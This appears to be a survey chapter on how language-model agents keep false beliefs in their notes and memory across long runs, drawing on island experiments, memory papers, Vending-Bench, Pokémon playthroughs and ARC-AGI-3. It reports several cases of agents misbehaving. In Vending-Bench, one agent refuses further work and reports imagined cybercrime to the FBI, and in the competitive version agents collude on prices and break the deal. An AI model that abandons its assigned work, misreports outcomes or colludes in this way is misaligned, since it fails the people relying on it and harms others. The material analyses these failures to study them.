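aTTT discards its adapter's changes when the run ends. Many agents instead save what they learn in text files and read them again later, which lets them carry a mistake forward as easily as a discovery. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, let agents write such notes for 30 hours, then edited the notes to find out what particular beliefs were worth.

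### Thirteen agents on an island

The agents, all named Eko, ran on the model Claude Opus 4.7 and controlled a body on a simulated island. The island has raised platforms, the tallest of which is called the Spire. Its loose objects are twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. An agent receives the position and shape of everything as text and has six commands, including Jump, Place and Throw. Throwing the rock hard enough creates more cubes, which the researchers left for the agents to discover.

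Cloos and colleagues gave the agents no task, because they mainly wanted to know whether the agents would do anything that counts as play. The agents built towers, drew pictures with the cubes and invented versions of bowling and basketball.

Every hour, the harness cleared the agent's context and reset the island, but kept the agent's files. These included a log of events, which the agent could only add to, and a file of knowledge and techniques, which it could rewrite. At the start of each session, the harness put the whole knowledge file into the context, along with a one-line summary of each logged event. The researchers added these resets because agents that relied on ordinary history compression became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

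Because of the resets, an agent keeps only what is in its files from one hour to the next. This makes its learning unusually easy to inspect and lets a researcher remove one piece of it.

### What the notes were worth

After the 30 hours, each of the 13 agents had one hour in a fresh copy of the island to pursue each of four goals. Thirteen new agents with empty notes had the same goals:

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours of notes | Agents with empty notes |
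|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Put objects on top of the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

The notes mostly helped. But on the last goal, two of the experienced agents built towers only four blocks high, shorter than the worst new agent's tower. Something in their notes may have made them perform worse.

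To find out how individual notes affected performance, Cloos and colleagues erased one piece of knowledge at a time. Agent 2 had discovered the trick with the rock. When they removed every mention of it from both files, the agent's average fell from six towers to two, the most that the original twelve cubes allow. Its scores on the other three goals did not change.

### Agent 7 and the thrown towers

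Agent 7 also knew how to make extra cubes, but it was among the weakest tower builders. It had falsely written in its notes that the Place command could not stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them into position instead.

Cloos and colleagues removed the belief from agent 7's files and ran the original and edited versions five times each. The edited version built significantly taller towers.

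This is strong causal evidence because the model, the island, the goal and the rest of the notes were the same. Comparing agent 7 with a better builder would be much weaker evidence, since the two would also differ in their 30 hours of experience. Deleting text does not help in general, as agent 2's result shows. Removing even a true note can have mixed effects. When the researchers removed the technique of jumping before a throw from agent 1's notes, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire, but it got more objects up there in total. It had probably gone back to carrying and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

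The evidence has limits. The researchers removed every mention of the belief at once, so the result doesn't show which mention caused the harm. They chose which three agents to edit, and the five runs of each version all repeat one agent's history. They also made 12 comparisons, which raises the risk of false positives, but they report four significant results, and chance alone would produce fewer than one on average.

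Agent 7 learned from an event in its run that permanently changed its behaviour, which is evidence against the idea that agents cannot learn within a task. But what it learned was false, and the claim was still in its notes after 30 hours. If the agent ever retested the claim, it did not correct the note.

### How a note protects itself

Agent 12 had a more damaging belief. It recorded as "verified" that a jump lifts the body by only about 0.02 metres, and later added the advice "Don't waste time trying to walk onto mesas" (the island's raised platforms). All the other agents recorded a way to climb by combining a jump with a move. Agent 12 never got onto a mesa, in its 30 hours or in the later tests.

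An agent that follows a note like this never makes the attempt that would prove it wrong, so the note goes uncorrected. This differs from the belief inertia of the household agents, which had received the correct observation. Agent 12's belief may not strictly count as perseveration, since the agent avoided the evidence instead of ignoring it.

The harness may have contributed, because its instructions for the knowledge file banned dates and any account of how a belief had developed. The instructions did require agents to separate what they had tested from what they suspected and to rewrite any belief that turned out to be false. But without the history, an agent that opens the file in hour 20 can't tell whether a "verified" claim rests on one quick attempt in hour 1 or on a dozen careful ones. Cloos and colleagues did not report testing a version of the file that kept this history.

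Other agents did correct themselves. Agent 9 had recorded that the rock could not be placed, but it tried again from a greater height and succeeded. It then used the rock as a step to reach the Spire.

Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two blocks, recorded ten catches out of ten and built a monument to celebrate. It then tried 50 cycles, and the program reported 50 successes in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent realised that it had mostly been grabbing each block again just after releasing it. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

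In both cases, the agent went back to something it had already recorded as settled. Agent 10 did so only to see whether a longer run would fail. It noticed the error because the result was physically impossible, so a less obvious mistake might have stayed in its notes.

### One observation and two false claims

Eko agents choose when to revise their notes. In some other harnesses, the model rewrites a short memory after every action, which gives it many more chances to correct a false claim, but also many more chances to copy it. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, studied agents with this kind of memory:

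pₜ = f(g, pₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here pₜ is the new memory, g is the current subtask, pₜ₋₁ is the old memory, aₜ₋₁ is the last action, oₜ is the new observation and f is the language model. The researchers call it self-consistency bias when a false claim already in pₜ₋₁ persists from one update to the next.

In one run, a single observation contradicted two claims in the agent's memory:

| Claim | Old memory | Observation | New memory |
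|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent is | Bathroom | Kitchen | Kitchen |
| What the metal pot contains | An unknown substance | Nothing | An unknown substance |

The model corrected the location in the new memory, so it had used the observation. But it kept the false claim about the pot even as later observations showed that the pot was empty. The claim eventually became vague and then disappeared, but the model never wrote that the pot was empty. Meanwhile, the location became wrong again after several updates, although the agent was still in the kitchen.

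Checking an agent's memory right after a correction can mislead anyone measuring whether agents learn from feedback. In this run, an evaluator who did so would have concluded that the agent had learned where it was, but the location error later returned. Choi and colleagues picked this run afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors persist or return.

The rest of their work tests whether extra training can produce a better memory. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to imitate demonstrations, and added one or more further objectives. These are the results on tasks absent from training:

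| Added training objective | ScienceWorld score | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2 | 92.5% |
| Predict a reward label for the step | 49.0 | 95.5% |
| Predict the next observation and memory | 44.5 | 91.8% |
| Match the meaning of a reference memory | 40.9 | 90.3% |
| React less to changes in the old memory | 48.6 | 94.8% |
| All four | 47.7 | 91.8% |

The objective of reacting less to the old memory is the one aimed most directly at inherited errors. The researchers altered the old memory, for instance by deleting a sentence or swapping the name of an object, and measured how much the model's internal representation of the new memory changed:

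ρ = ‖q − q̃‖ / (‖φ(p) − φ(p̃)‖ + δ)

In this ratio, p and p̃ are the original and altered old memories, and φ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The resulting representations of the new memory are q and q̃, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training penalised the model when ρ was above 1, which means that a change in the old memory had grown larger in the new one. A model could also satisfy this objective by making little use of its history, which would remove useful facts along with errors.

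Predicting the reward label gave the best scores and stayed ahead after a further stage of reinforcement learning. In ALFWorld, though, it beat plain imitation by four tasks out of 134. More importantly, the researchers did not count false claims in the memories, so the scores do not show that any objective made errors less persistent.

### Errors that come back after deletion

Deleting a false note may not be enough to get rid of it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, studied agents that save material from finished tasks to help with later ones. Such an agent can save the trajectory itself, or it can save an abstraction, meaning a rule, summary or skill that it has inferred from trajectories. A wrong rule does direct harm whenever the agent retrieves and follows it. The researchers use the term error reproduction for a more roundabout process, in which the rule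 affects how the agent acts, the harness saves the resulting trajectory, and the agent later infers the same mistake from that trajectory:

old rule → trajectory → retrieved records → new rule

For example, if someone had deleted the rule about throwing from Agent 7's knowledge file but left an event log full of entries about thrown towers, the agent could have read the log and concluded again that throwing is how to build a tower. Cloos and colleagues ruled this out by editing both files.

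The proposed remedy, Anti-Persistence, keeps the trajectories and their outcomes but never stores the rules. For each new task, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks. Depending on what has worked before, it either uses these records directly or writes temporary advice from them, such as a plan based on past successes or a list of mistakes to avoid. It discards the advice after the task.

Wang and colleagues compared this with other kinds of memory using three open models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and WebShop. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, with its weights fixed, and then attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark, the success rates were:

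| What the agent stores | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Trajectories | 53.5% |
| Abstractions | 49.0% |
| Trajectories and abstractions | 49.3% |
| Trajectories, with temporary advice | 59.9% |

On average, every kind of memory beat having none, so the paper's title is too broad. The title does fit the comparison between storing trajectories alone and storing abstractions as well. In ScienceWorld, Llama-4-Scout solved 20.0% of tasks with trajectories alone but only 7.2% with both trajectories and abstractions, less than the 9.4% it solved with no memory.

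A more direct test compared two versions of the agent that both wrote advice for the current task. One discarded the advice afterwards and the other stored it for later use. The version that discarded its advice did better in all four comparisons. The difference was large for Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld (54.7% against 26.7%) and small for Qwen3-Coder-Next (96.0% against 92.7%).

These results are good evidence that stored advice can do harm, but they don't show that the harm comes from agents reproducing errors. Advice could also do harm because it is correct for one task and wrong for the next, or because it takes up space in the context.

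To check whether one rule passes its error to the next, the researchers flagged any rule whose use coincided with a success rate at least five percentage points lower. In most of the six settings they checked, a new rule was more likely to be flagged if the records behind it came from runs that had used a flagged rule. This is only a correlation, because hard tasks could produce both low success and bad rules without any error passing between rules. Anti-Persistence also leaves the old trajectories in place, so a mistake could still return through them.

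### Rules that have to pass a test

Discarding every rule also means working out the good ones again each time. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBelief*, propose keeping rules but not letting the agent rely on them until they have passed independent tests. Each rule takes the form

C ∧ A ⇒ Y

which means that if condition C holds and the agent does A, then it should observe Y. Agent 12's belief would read: if the agent is standing beside a platform and jumps towards it, it will stay on the ground.

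A new rule begins as a hypothesis, usually after an action has had an unexpected result. It can't guide the agent's plans until the evidence for it meets three minimums:

N_ep ≥ τ_ep, N_bind ≥ τ_bind and N_test ≥ τ_test

These are the numbers of separate episodes, different objects and independent tests that support the rule, and each τ is a threshold fixed before the experiments. The event that prompted the hypothesis is never enough to approve it. A success that came from following the rule doesn't count as new support.

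The evidence can come from ordinary actions or an experiment. Before an experiment, the system specifies which results would support the rule and which would refute it. If the required condition did not hold, the test counts as inconclusive.

When an approved rule fails, the system first narrows it to the cases that the remaining evidence supports. If too little evidence remains, the rule becomes a hypothesis again, and if repeated failures leave it with no support, the system stops using it. A fixed procedure determines the rule's status, whereas Agent 12's template let the agent label a claim "verified" after whatever test it thought sufficient.

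Wang and colleagues tested EvoBelief with Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4, and it had the highest success rate in all eight comparisons on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. These are the ALFWorld results for GPT-5.4, with and without a separate memory of past actions and their effects:

| System | Without the memory | With the memory |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Same system, but learned rules have no influence | 44.8% | 55.2% |
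| WorldEvolver, which learns from failed predictions | 61.9% | 72.4% |
| EvoBelief | 76.1% | 76.9% |

The comparison with the second row suggests that learned rules help, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from testing the rules rather than just having them. WorldEvolver also updates its knowledge during the run, and with the memory switched on, EvoBelief led it by only 4.5 percentage points. The baseline scores are also low for ALFWorld. Gemini 3 Flash solved nearly every ALFWorld task in the LAMB experiments, though with a different harness and different limits.

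EvoBelief's other results are closer to the problem of outdated notes. In MiniGrid, which consists of simple grid worlds, the researchers changed how the environment worked without telling the agent, and EvoBelief revised its old rules and recovered. In a simulated reactor laboratory, where the agent had to discover numerical laws by experiment, it completed 83.3% of the normal tasks and 58.3% of the harder ones, while the baseline systems completed none.

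This procedure would probably have caught a belief based on one unlucky attempt, but it offers less protection if the test itself is faulty. If agent 12 had measured its jumps wrongly in the same way every time, repeating the measurement in new places would have supported the false rule until the system approved it. EvoBelief does not run experiments on questions that an approved rule already answers, so after that the agent could discover the mistake only through an ordinary action, and it would have little reason to try climbing if it believed climbing was impossible.

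## A vending business and Pokémon: mistakes over thousands of steps

Most of the agents described so far worked for a few dozen steps. In two public settings, a simulated vending machine business and the video game Pokémon, agents have run for thousands of steps, long enough to act on one false belief through hundreds of observations. Cloos and colleagues edited agents' notes in the island experiment to see what would change. Nobody did that in these runs, so they are weaker evidence about causes, but they do show how long a mistake can last when nothing stops the agent.

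### The simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders stock by email and receives it a few days later. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the weather and the choice of products. The agent must pay a fee of $2 a day. A run lasts for up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

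The harness shows the model the last 30,000 tokens of its history and provides three kinds of storage for notes. It has no critic and writes no summaries. A second agent does the physical work, such as moving goods from storage into the machine. Whenever the model writes a message without calling a tool, the harness tells it to continue its mission by using its tools.

None of the individual jobs is hard, and some runs went well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with cash and stock worth $2,218 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that went wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lowest result was $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

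### One false belief about a delivery

The breakdowns usually began when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. After placing an order, it received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it told the second agent to stock the machine from storage. The goods could arrive later in the day, in which case the second agent reported that they weren't there. The agent could have solved the problem by checking again that evening.

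In its shortest run, about 18 simulated days long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet didn't check. It treated the error as a system failure and formed another false belief, that the business would fail after ten days without sales. It was searching for emergency contacts at message 190, and at message 245 it announced by email that the business was closing.

The simulation had no way to close the business, so the daily fee continued. At message 311, the agent complained of unauthorised charges, and at message 359 it reported them to the FBI as a cybercrime. It refused to work from message 391 onward. The harness kept sending the same instruction until the run ended at message 1,076. By the agent's count, it had lost $24 in fees and still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days.

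The fee was evidence that the business was still open. The agent already believed the business had closed, so it interpreted the fee as theft.

Other models made the same delivery mistake and then failed in different ways. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods had arrived, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It sent a demand every day and cut the deadline from 30 days to one second. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing that it would use a tool instead of calling it. It repeated almost the same sentence and made no working call for about 1,300 messages. That looks like the copying that Gumaan measured, but the harness also contributed, because its standard reminder never explained that the tool call was in the wrong format.

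One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered after declaring its business a failure at message 245. More than 800 messages later, it reread an email about a delivery and noticed that the date was after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It then restocked and made some sales. The model could draw the right conclusion from an old email, but nothing had prompted it to reread the email sooner.

### Did the breakdowns begin when the context was full?

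Backlund and Petersson compared the average day each model's context filled up, at 30,000 tokens, with the average day it stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's context filled after 51 days, and its sales stopped after 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling after eight days, although its context would normally take 32 to fill. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two measures was only 0.167. They conclude that a growing context can't fully explain the breakdowns.

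The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation adds little support. One model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, largely determines the result. Its context took 111 days to fill, and its mean and minimum scores are identical, which suggests that it had only one run. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even this higher figure wouldn't show that a full context causes failure, because a model that writes less each day fills its context later and also gets through more days before it reaches the message limit.

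The comparison also tests only one way the context could matter. Once the context is full, the harness starts dropping the oldest messages. On average, seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, three of them within a week of it. Lost information may have contributed to some of those failures, but it is a less likely cause of the delivery mistake, because the email and the error that contradicted it came only a few simulated days apart.

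In a separate test, Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini 10,000, 30,000 or 60,000 tokens of history, and it did worse with more. This is evidence against simple forgetting as the explanation, but they ran each version only five times, and the results varied a lot between runs.

### Vending-Bench 2 in 2026

Andon Labs has since replaced the test with a harder one. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, each run now lasts a simulated year, and the score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, customers demand refunds, and deliveries arrive late or not at all, so the delays that derailed many early runs are now a deliberate part of the test. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, and Epoch AI notes that even the best models reach only a small fraction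 of that.

The harness has changed too. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary, the model has 69,000 tokens of context, which the harness trims automatically, and tools for notes and reminders. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed a reminder to check for a late delivery and didn't have one. So if newer models avoid the old breakdowns, the harness may be part of the reason.

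Newer models have not always done better. Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (May 2026) rated that model much worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A post relayed by the site Backlist points to an explanation in Anthropic's documentation, which states that Opus 4.8 was not robust against adversarial agents.

Andon Labs also runs a version in which several agents compete. Vending Times reported in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) that Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year in this version with an average of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This figure isn't comparable to the $63,000 estimate, which is for a machine without rivals. The problems in this version were also different. The agents coordinated their prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

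The main findings no longer include agents that close the business or stop calling tools, probably because agents have improved. The evidence is weak, however, because an average balance can hide one collapsed run in five. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with vending machines at several sites, tracks separate parts of the work because a final result is little help in explaining why an agent succeeded or failed.

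Experience with a real shop also suggests that the harness contributes to agents' mistakes. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, ran a small business with an agent called Claudius. In its report on the second phase, Anthropic attributes many of the early problems to a lack of tools. It changed several things between the phases, so it can't tell how much each change helped.

### Gemini and an item that did not exist

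In Pokémon Red and Blue, the player explores towns and caves, collects creatures and trains them to fight. To finish either game, the player has to beat eight gym leaders and then a champion. Many routes stay closed until the player finds an item or learns a skill somewhere else, so a wrong idea about what to do next can waste a lot of time.

Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at Pokémon Blue in March 2025. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, reports that it finished the game after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. A second run, with a later version of the model and a harness that stayed the same throughout, took 406.5 hours.

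In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants an item called Tea, which does not exist in Blue. Gemini had evidently learned about both versions in training. Several times, it decided it needed the Tea and spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

The harness could make such a mistake last longer. Gemini kept lists of goals, and every 100 turns it replaced its recent history with a summary. If it wrote a false goal into these records, it read that goal again on every later turn. The Google report calls this context poisoning and says it can take a very long time to undo. False claims persisted in the same way in the island agents' notes, but here a false claim could appear in several places at once.

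Every 25 turns, the harness had a second instance of Gemini act as a critic and check the run for hallucinations. But the critic read the same context as the player, including the false goals, and the report names it as one source of the fixations. A critic needs some independent evidence, or it may confirm the mistake.

For the second run, Zhang told the model to play as if it had never seen the game and to ignore what it remembered about items and events. It then avoided several mistakes of this type. The instruction may also have kept it from using some useful knowledge. Other things had also changed between the runs.

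The report describes a second kind of repetition, in which Gemini tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans when the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens. This fits the experiments on copying and GPT-4o mini's poor results with a larger memory. Google calls the observation anecdotal, and nobody shortened the context at the same point in the game to see whether the repetition stopped.

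Gemini once spent four hours stuck on a sloping road that pushes the player south, on a square whose only exit was to the north. A person could escape by pressing buttons quickly, but the harness put a delay between presses. Gemini tried to walk out or to use an escape item and a digging move, none of which worked there. Then it used Fly, a move that carries the player to a town they have already visited. Four hours is a long time, but Gemini found this solution without any change to the harness, and it can't have come from a walkthrough because the trap doesn't exist in the ordinary game.

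### Where the Claude models got stuck

Anthropic had started its own run earlier, on Pokémon Red. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges, while Claude 3.0 Sonnet never left the house where the game begins. It praises the newer model for trying multiple strategies and questioning its assumptions.

People who watched the public stream saw weaker play. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, an early cave, in one run. An average person finishes the whole game in 26 hours. Anthropic's David Hershey, who built the harness, discussed the project in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. In one run, Claude wrongly believed it had got through Mt. Moon and deleted its notes on the cave. Another promising run ended in a loop because Claude didn't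 realise it had to talk to a character called Bill.

The next four Claude models got no further in the story than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had. Observers report several long delays for the models after them, including these:

| Model | Where it got stuck | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Outside the fourth gym | About 8,000 steps, or 4 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Silph Co., an office building | About 50,000 steps |
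| Claude Opus 4.5 | A mansion with switches and barriers | About 112,000 steps |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Victory Road, the last cave | Months, until the run ended |

*Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* describes the delay at the gym in detail. To get in, the player has to cut down a small tree. Claude knew that it needed the cutting move, but it didn't recognise the tree. It circled the top of the building for four days, trying to walk through walls and to cut through the roof. Its attempts varied, but they were all based on the idea that the way in was through the building itself.

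Eventually, Claude left to do another part of the game. When it came back more than 13,000 steps later, it found the tree almost at once. It had needed no new skill, so its earlier context may have kept it from seeing the answer. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a description of the harness, explains that Claude writes a summary whenever its history passes a set number of turns. By the time it returned, the record of its circling had presumably shrunk to a few lines or disappeared. Claude may also just have been lucky, and we can't tell which from a single visit.

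The delay in Silph Co. was more like the search for Tea. Claude needed a key card that was lying on the floor, but it had decided that items on the floor were worthless. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes how Claude searched the same floors for weeks and ignored the card on the rare occasions when it saw it, even though the harness had put a small text label on the card. Claude eventually picked it up for no reason that observers could identify, and nothing suggests that it had learned what was wrong with its belief.

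According to the Opus 4.5 write-up, a single false note could hold Claude back for days, while a good one let it repeat a route almost as well as a person would. A viewer recalls that Opus 4.6 wrote down what the floor switches in Victory Road looked like, which helped it with later puzzles, but then deleted the note while tidying its files.

Viewers disagree about why Opus 4.6 got stuck. The main write-up attributes this to poor vision, because the model had to push boulders onto switches it couldn't see. If so, better vision would fix the problem. One viewer argues instead that Claude failed to follow up its own hypothesis, since it saw an odd-looking tile, considered that it might be a switch, and often dismissed it as decoration. A systematic reading of the transcripts could settle this, but neither explanation is based on one.

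These disagreements are a reason to be cautious about the whole record. The write-ups come from fans who picked out the most striking moments of a very long stream, and a few are even weaker evidence than that. *On getting unstuck* claims that Claude made all its creatures faint in Mt. Moon because it hoped to reappear somewhere new, but the essay's list of episodes came from asking Claude Opus 4.7. *The blackout strategy*, by someone who followed the run, is better evidence that the strategy began in Mt. Moon. Google's report describes Gemini doing the same thing, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one model.

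Each model's playthrough is also a single run, so the results are anecdotal. If Opus 4.5 had happened to pick up the key card on its first visit, its run would have been tens of thousands of steps shorter.

### Better models or better harnesses?

Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026. By then, the harness had changed as well, though not always in Claude's favour:

| Aid | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) |
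|---|---|---|---|
| View of the game | Screenshots and text taken from the game's memory | Screenshots | Screenshots, with a tool to zoom in |
| Navigation | A map that fills in as the player explores, plus helpers for routes and boulder puzzles | A navigation tool | Walkable squares marked on the screen |
| Records | Goals, and summaries every 100 turns | Summaries and a file of knowledge | Memory files and saved screenshots |
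| Critic | Every 25 turns | Yes | Removed |

The clearest evidence that the model matters comes from Google. In the same harness, Gemini 2.5 Flash made much slower progress than Gemini 2.5 Pro and often failed to find even simple routes. Only the model differed, but the comparison used very few runs.

The Claude record is harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, whereas Opus 4.5 had spent well over 150,000 on Silph Co. and the mansion alone. The write-ups attribute this difference to the model. Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road without the new zoom tool, which also suggests that the model itself had improved. But the harness now let it press more buttons in a single step, so its step count isn't comparable with the earlier ones. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to throw away the item that teaches Dig. Earlier Claude models had used that move to leave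 caves when they got stuck, which reset the puzzles inside.

Observers also believe that newer models notice sooner when something isn't working. Opus 4.5 got out of loops faster than its predecessors, and Opus 4.7 seemed faster still, although the write-up found it a bit more stubborn than Opus 4.6. One viewer points out that changing course isn't always an improvement. Opus 4.7 often left caves it could have finished, did something else and had to travel back. In Rock Tunnel, it left to fetch a move that lights up the dark, even though the harness already marked the squares it could walk on.

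A strong harness can make up for many of a model's weaknesses. With a map and good prompts, GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal in 9,454 steps and 108 hours, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had needed 106,505 steps to finish Blue, a shorter game. But models have come to need less of this help. Around March 2026, a Gemini model finished Blue with a harness roughly as simple as Claude's, without the map or the special helpers, though it could still write its own programs to find routes.

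Later in 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished the game from screenshots alone, with a minimal harness and no maps or navigation aids. If so, most of the aids in the table are no longer necessary. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, a blog post about an attempt to repeat the run, notes that Anthropic published no step count, cost or number of attempts, so we don't know how often Fable 5 got stuck.

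The models' training data included walkthroughs of the game, which complicates all of these comparisons. The first Gemini run got past one early town because the model recalled that a tree blocked the exit, and later Claude models recalled this too. A newer model may therefore play better because it remembers more about the game, not because it learns more from its mistakes. Running the older models in the newest harness would test the harness's effect, but nobody has done this for Claude because a full game takes too long and costs too much.

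## ARC-AGI-3: wrong theories and a changed harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of original puzzle games. Separating the model's contribution from the harness's is easier here than in Pokémon, because no walkthroughs existed when the benchmark appeared and researchers have since varied the model and the harness separately.

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. On each turn, the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and chooses one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or what counts as winning, so it must work out both by acting. The grid doesn't change while the agent thinks. Each game has at least six levels. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

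Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games in this sense, but a typical person may well fail some of them.

An agent's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level it completes, it receives

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more in the total. To limit costs, ARC Prize also stops an agent that has used five times the human median on a level.

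An agent that follows a wrong theory for a long time therefore scores almost nothing, even if it eventually corrects itself. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. That score alone doesn't show whether it never revised its theories or revised them too late.

### Three ways to misunderstand a game

In May 2026, ARC Prize read 160 replays and reasoning traces from two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games, a harder set that ARC Prize uses for official results. According to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize researchers wrote down the correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand.

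Most often, a model correctly identified what an action did but failed to work out what the action was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture. By step 4, Opus 4.7 had identified that one key rotated the container, and by step 6 it had observed that another key applied paint. It never combined the two findings and scored 0%.

The models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about combining keys, as the arcade game Breakout, and cd82 as a sand simulation. It built a theory of the whole game from a superficial resemblance, then wasted actions testing it.

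In other runs, a model completed a level without understanding why its actions had worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while falsely believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to finish anyway. The next level required the player to match and push shapes, but Opus 4.7 extended its false belief into a new rule, that clicking on each target would fill it, and the run never recovered.

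A model could also lose a theory that was right, as Opus 4.7 did in ar25:

1. By step 4, it had worked out that movements in the game were mirrored, and it went on to complete the first level.
2. At step 227, during the second level, it discovered that the axis of the mirror could be moved. This was the new rule it needed.
3. It then drifted to rules that did not exist, such as having to punch holes and perform a flip.

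Its score for the game was 0.15%.

These two runs need opposite remedies. A reminder to question its assumptions might have helped Opus 4.7 in ka59, where it held on to a false belief, but in ar25 the same reminder could have made it abandon a correct belief even sooner.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle on one theory early and act on it confidently, whether or not it was right. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, often including the correct one, but didn't turn the correct one into a plan. In ar25 it noticed the mirror effect, then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In ka59 it correctly identified two targets and a second character it could switch to, but never committed to using them. Only the Opus 4.7 pattern is perseveration, because GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had already answered.

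That contrast should be treated with some caution because the two models did not play under quite the same conditions. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize ran it separately in a mode that asked it to describe its reasoning more explicitly. This may have led it to list more interpretations. ARC Prize also gives examples of each failure without saying how many of the 160 runs showed it.

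The next Claude model, Opus 4.8, made only modest progress, scoring 1.5% (ARC Prize, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, 1 June 2026). It described the games in terms of objects and systems, whereas Opus 4.7 had described pictures. It did well on early levels but still committed to a wrong sub-goal.

### The reasoning that the harness deleted

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) blames the harness for much of the models' apparent inability to learn within a task. GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%. OpenAI's researchers looked through some of its runs and found that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action.

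Sol reasons privately before it replies. On the next turn, the official harness showed it the grids, its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them. For example, Sol might reason that a key probably rotates the container, then press it to check. When the new grid arrives, Sol no longer has the reason for the test unless it wrote that reason in its reply. It has to interpret the game again from the record of moves, and it may form a different theory each time.

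The instructions did include the line "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so the model could have put its theory in its reply. But OpenAI trains and deploys its models with their private reasoning kept in the history, so they have had little need to learn to write everything in both their reasoning and their replies.

In the running-sum experiment, removing old reasoning may have protected thinking models from their own past errors. But in an unfamiliar game, the agent's old reasoning contains most of what it has learned, so removing it does much more harm.

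The harness also deleted the oldest messages whenever the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold only about 42 grids. If the same limit applied when Opus 4.7 played ar25, the harness had deleted the first level's grids well before step 227.

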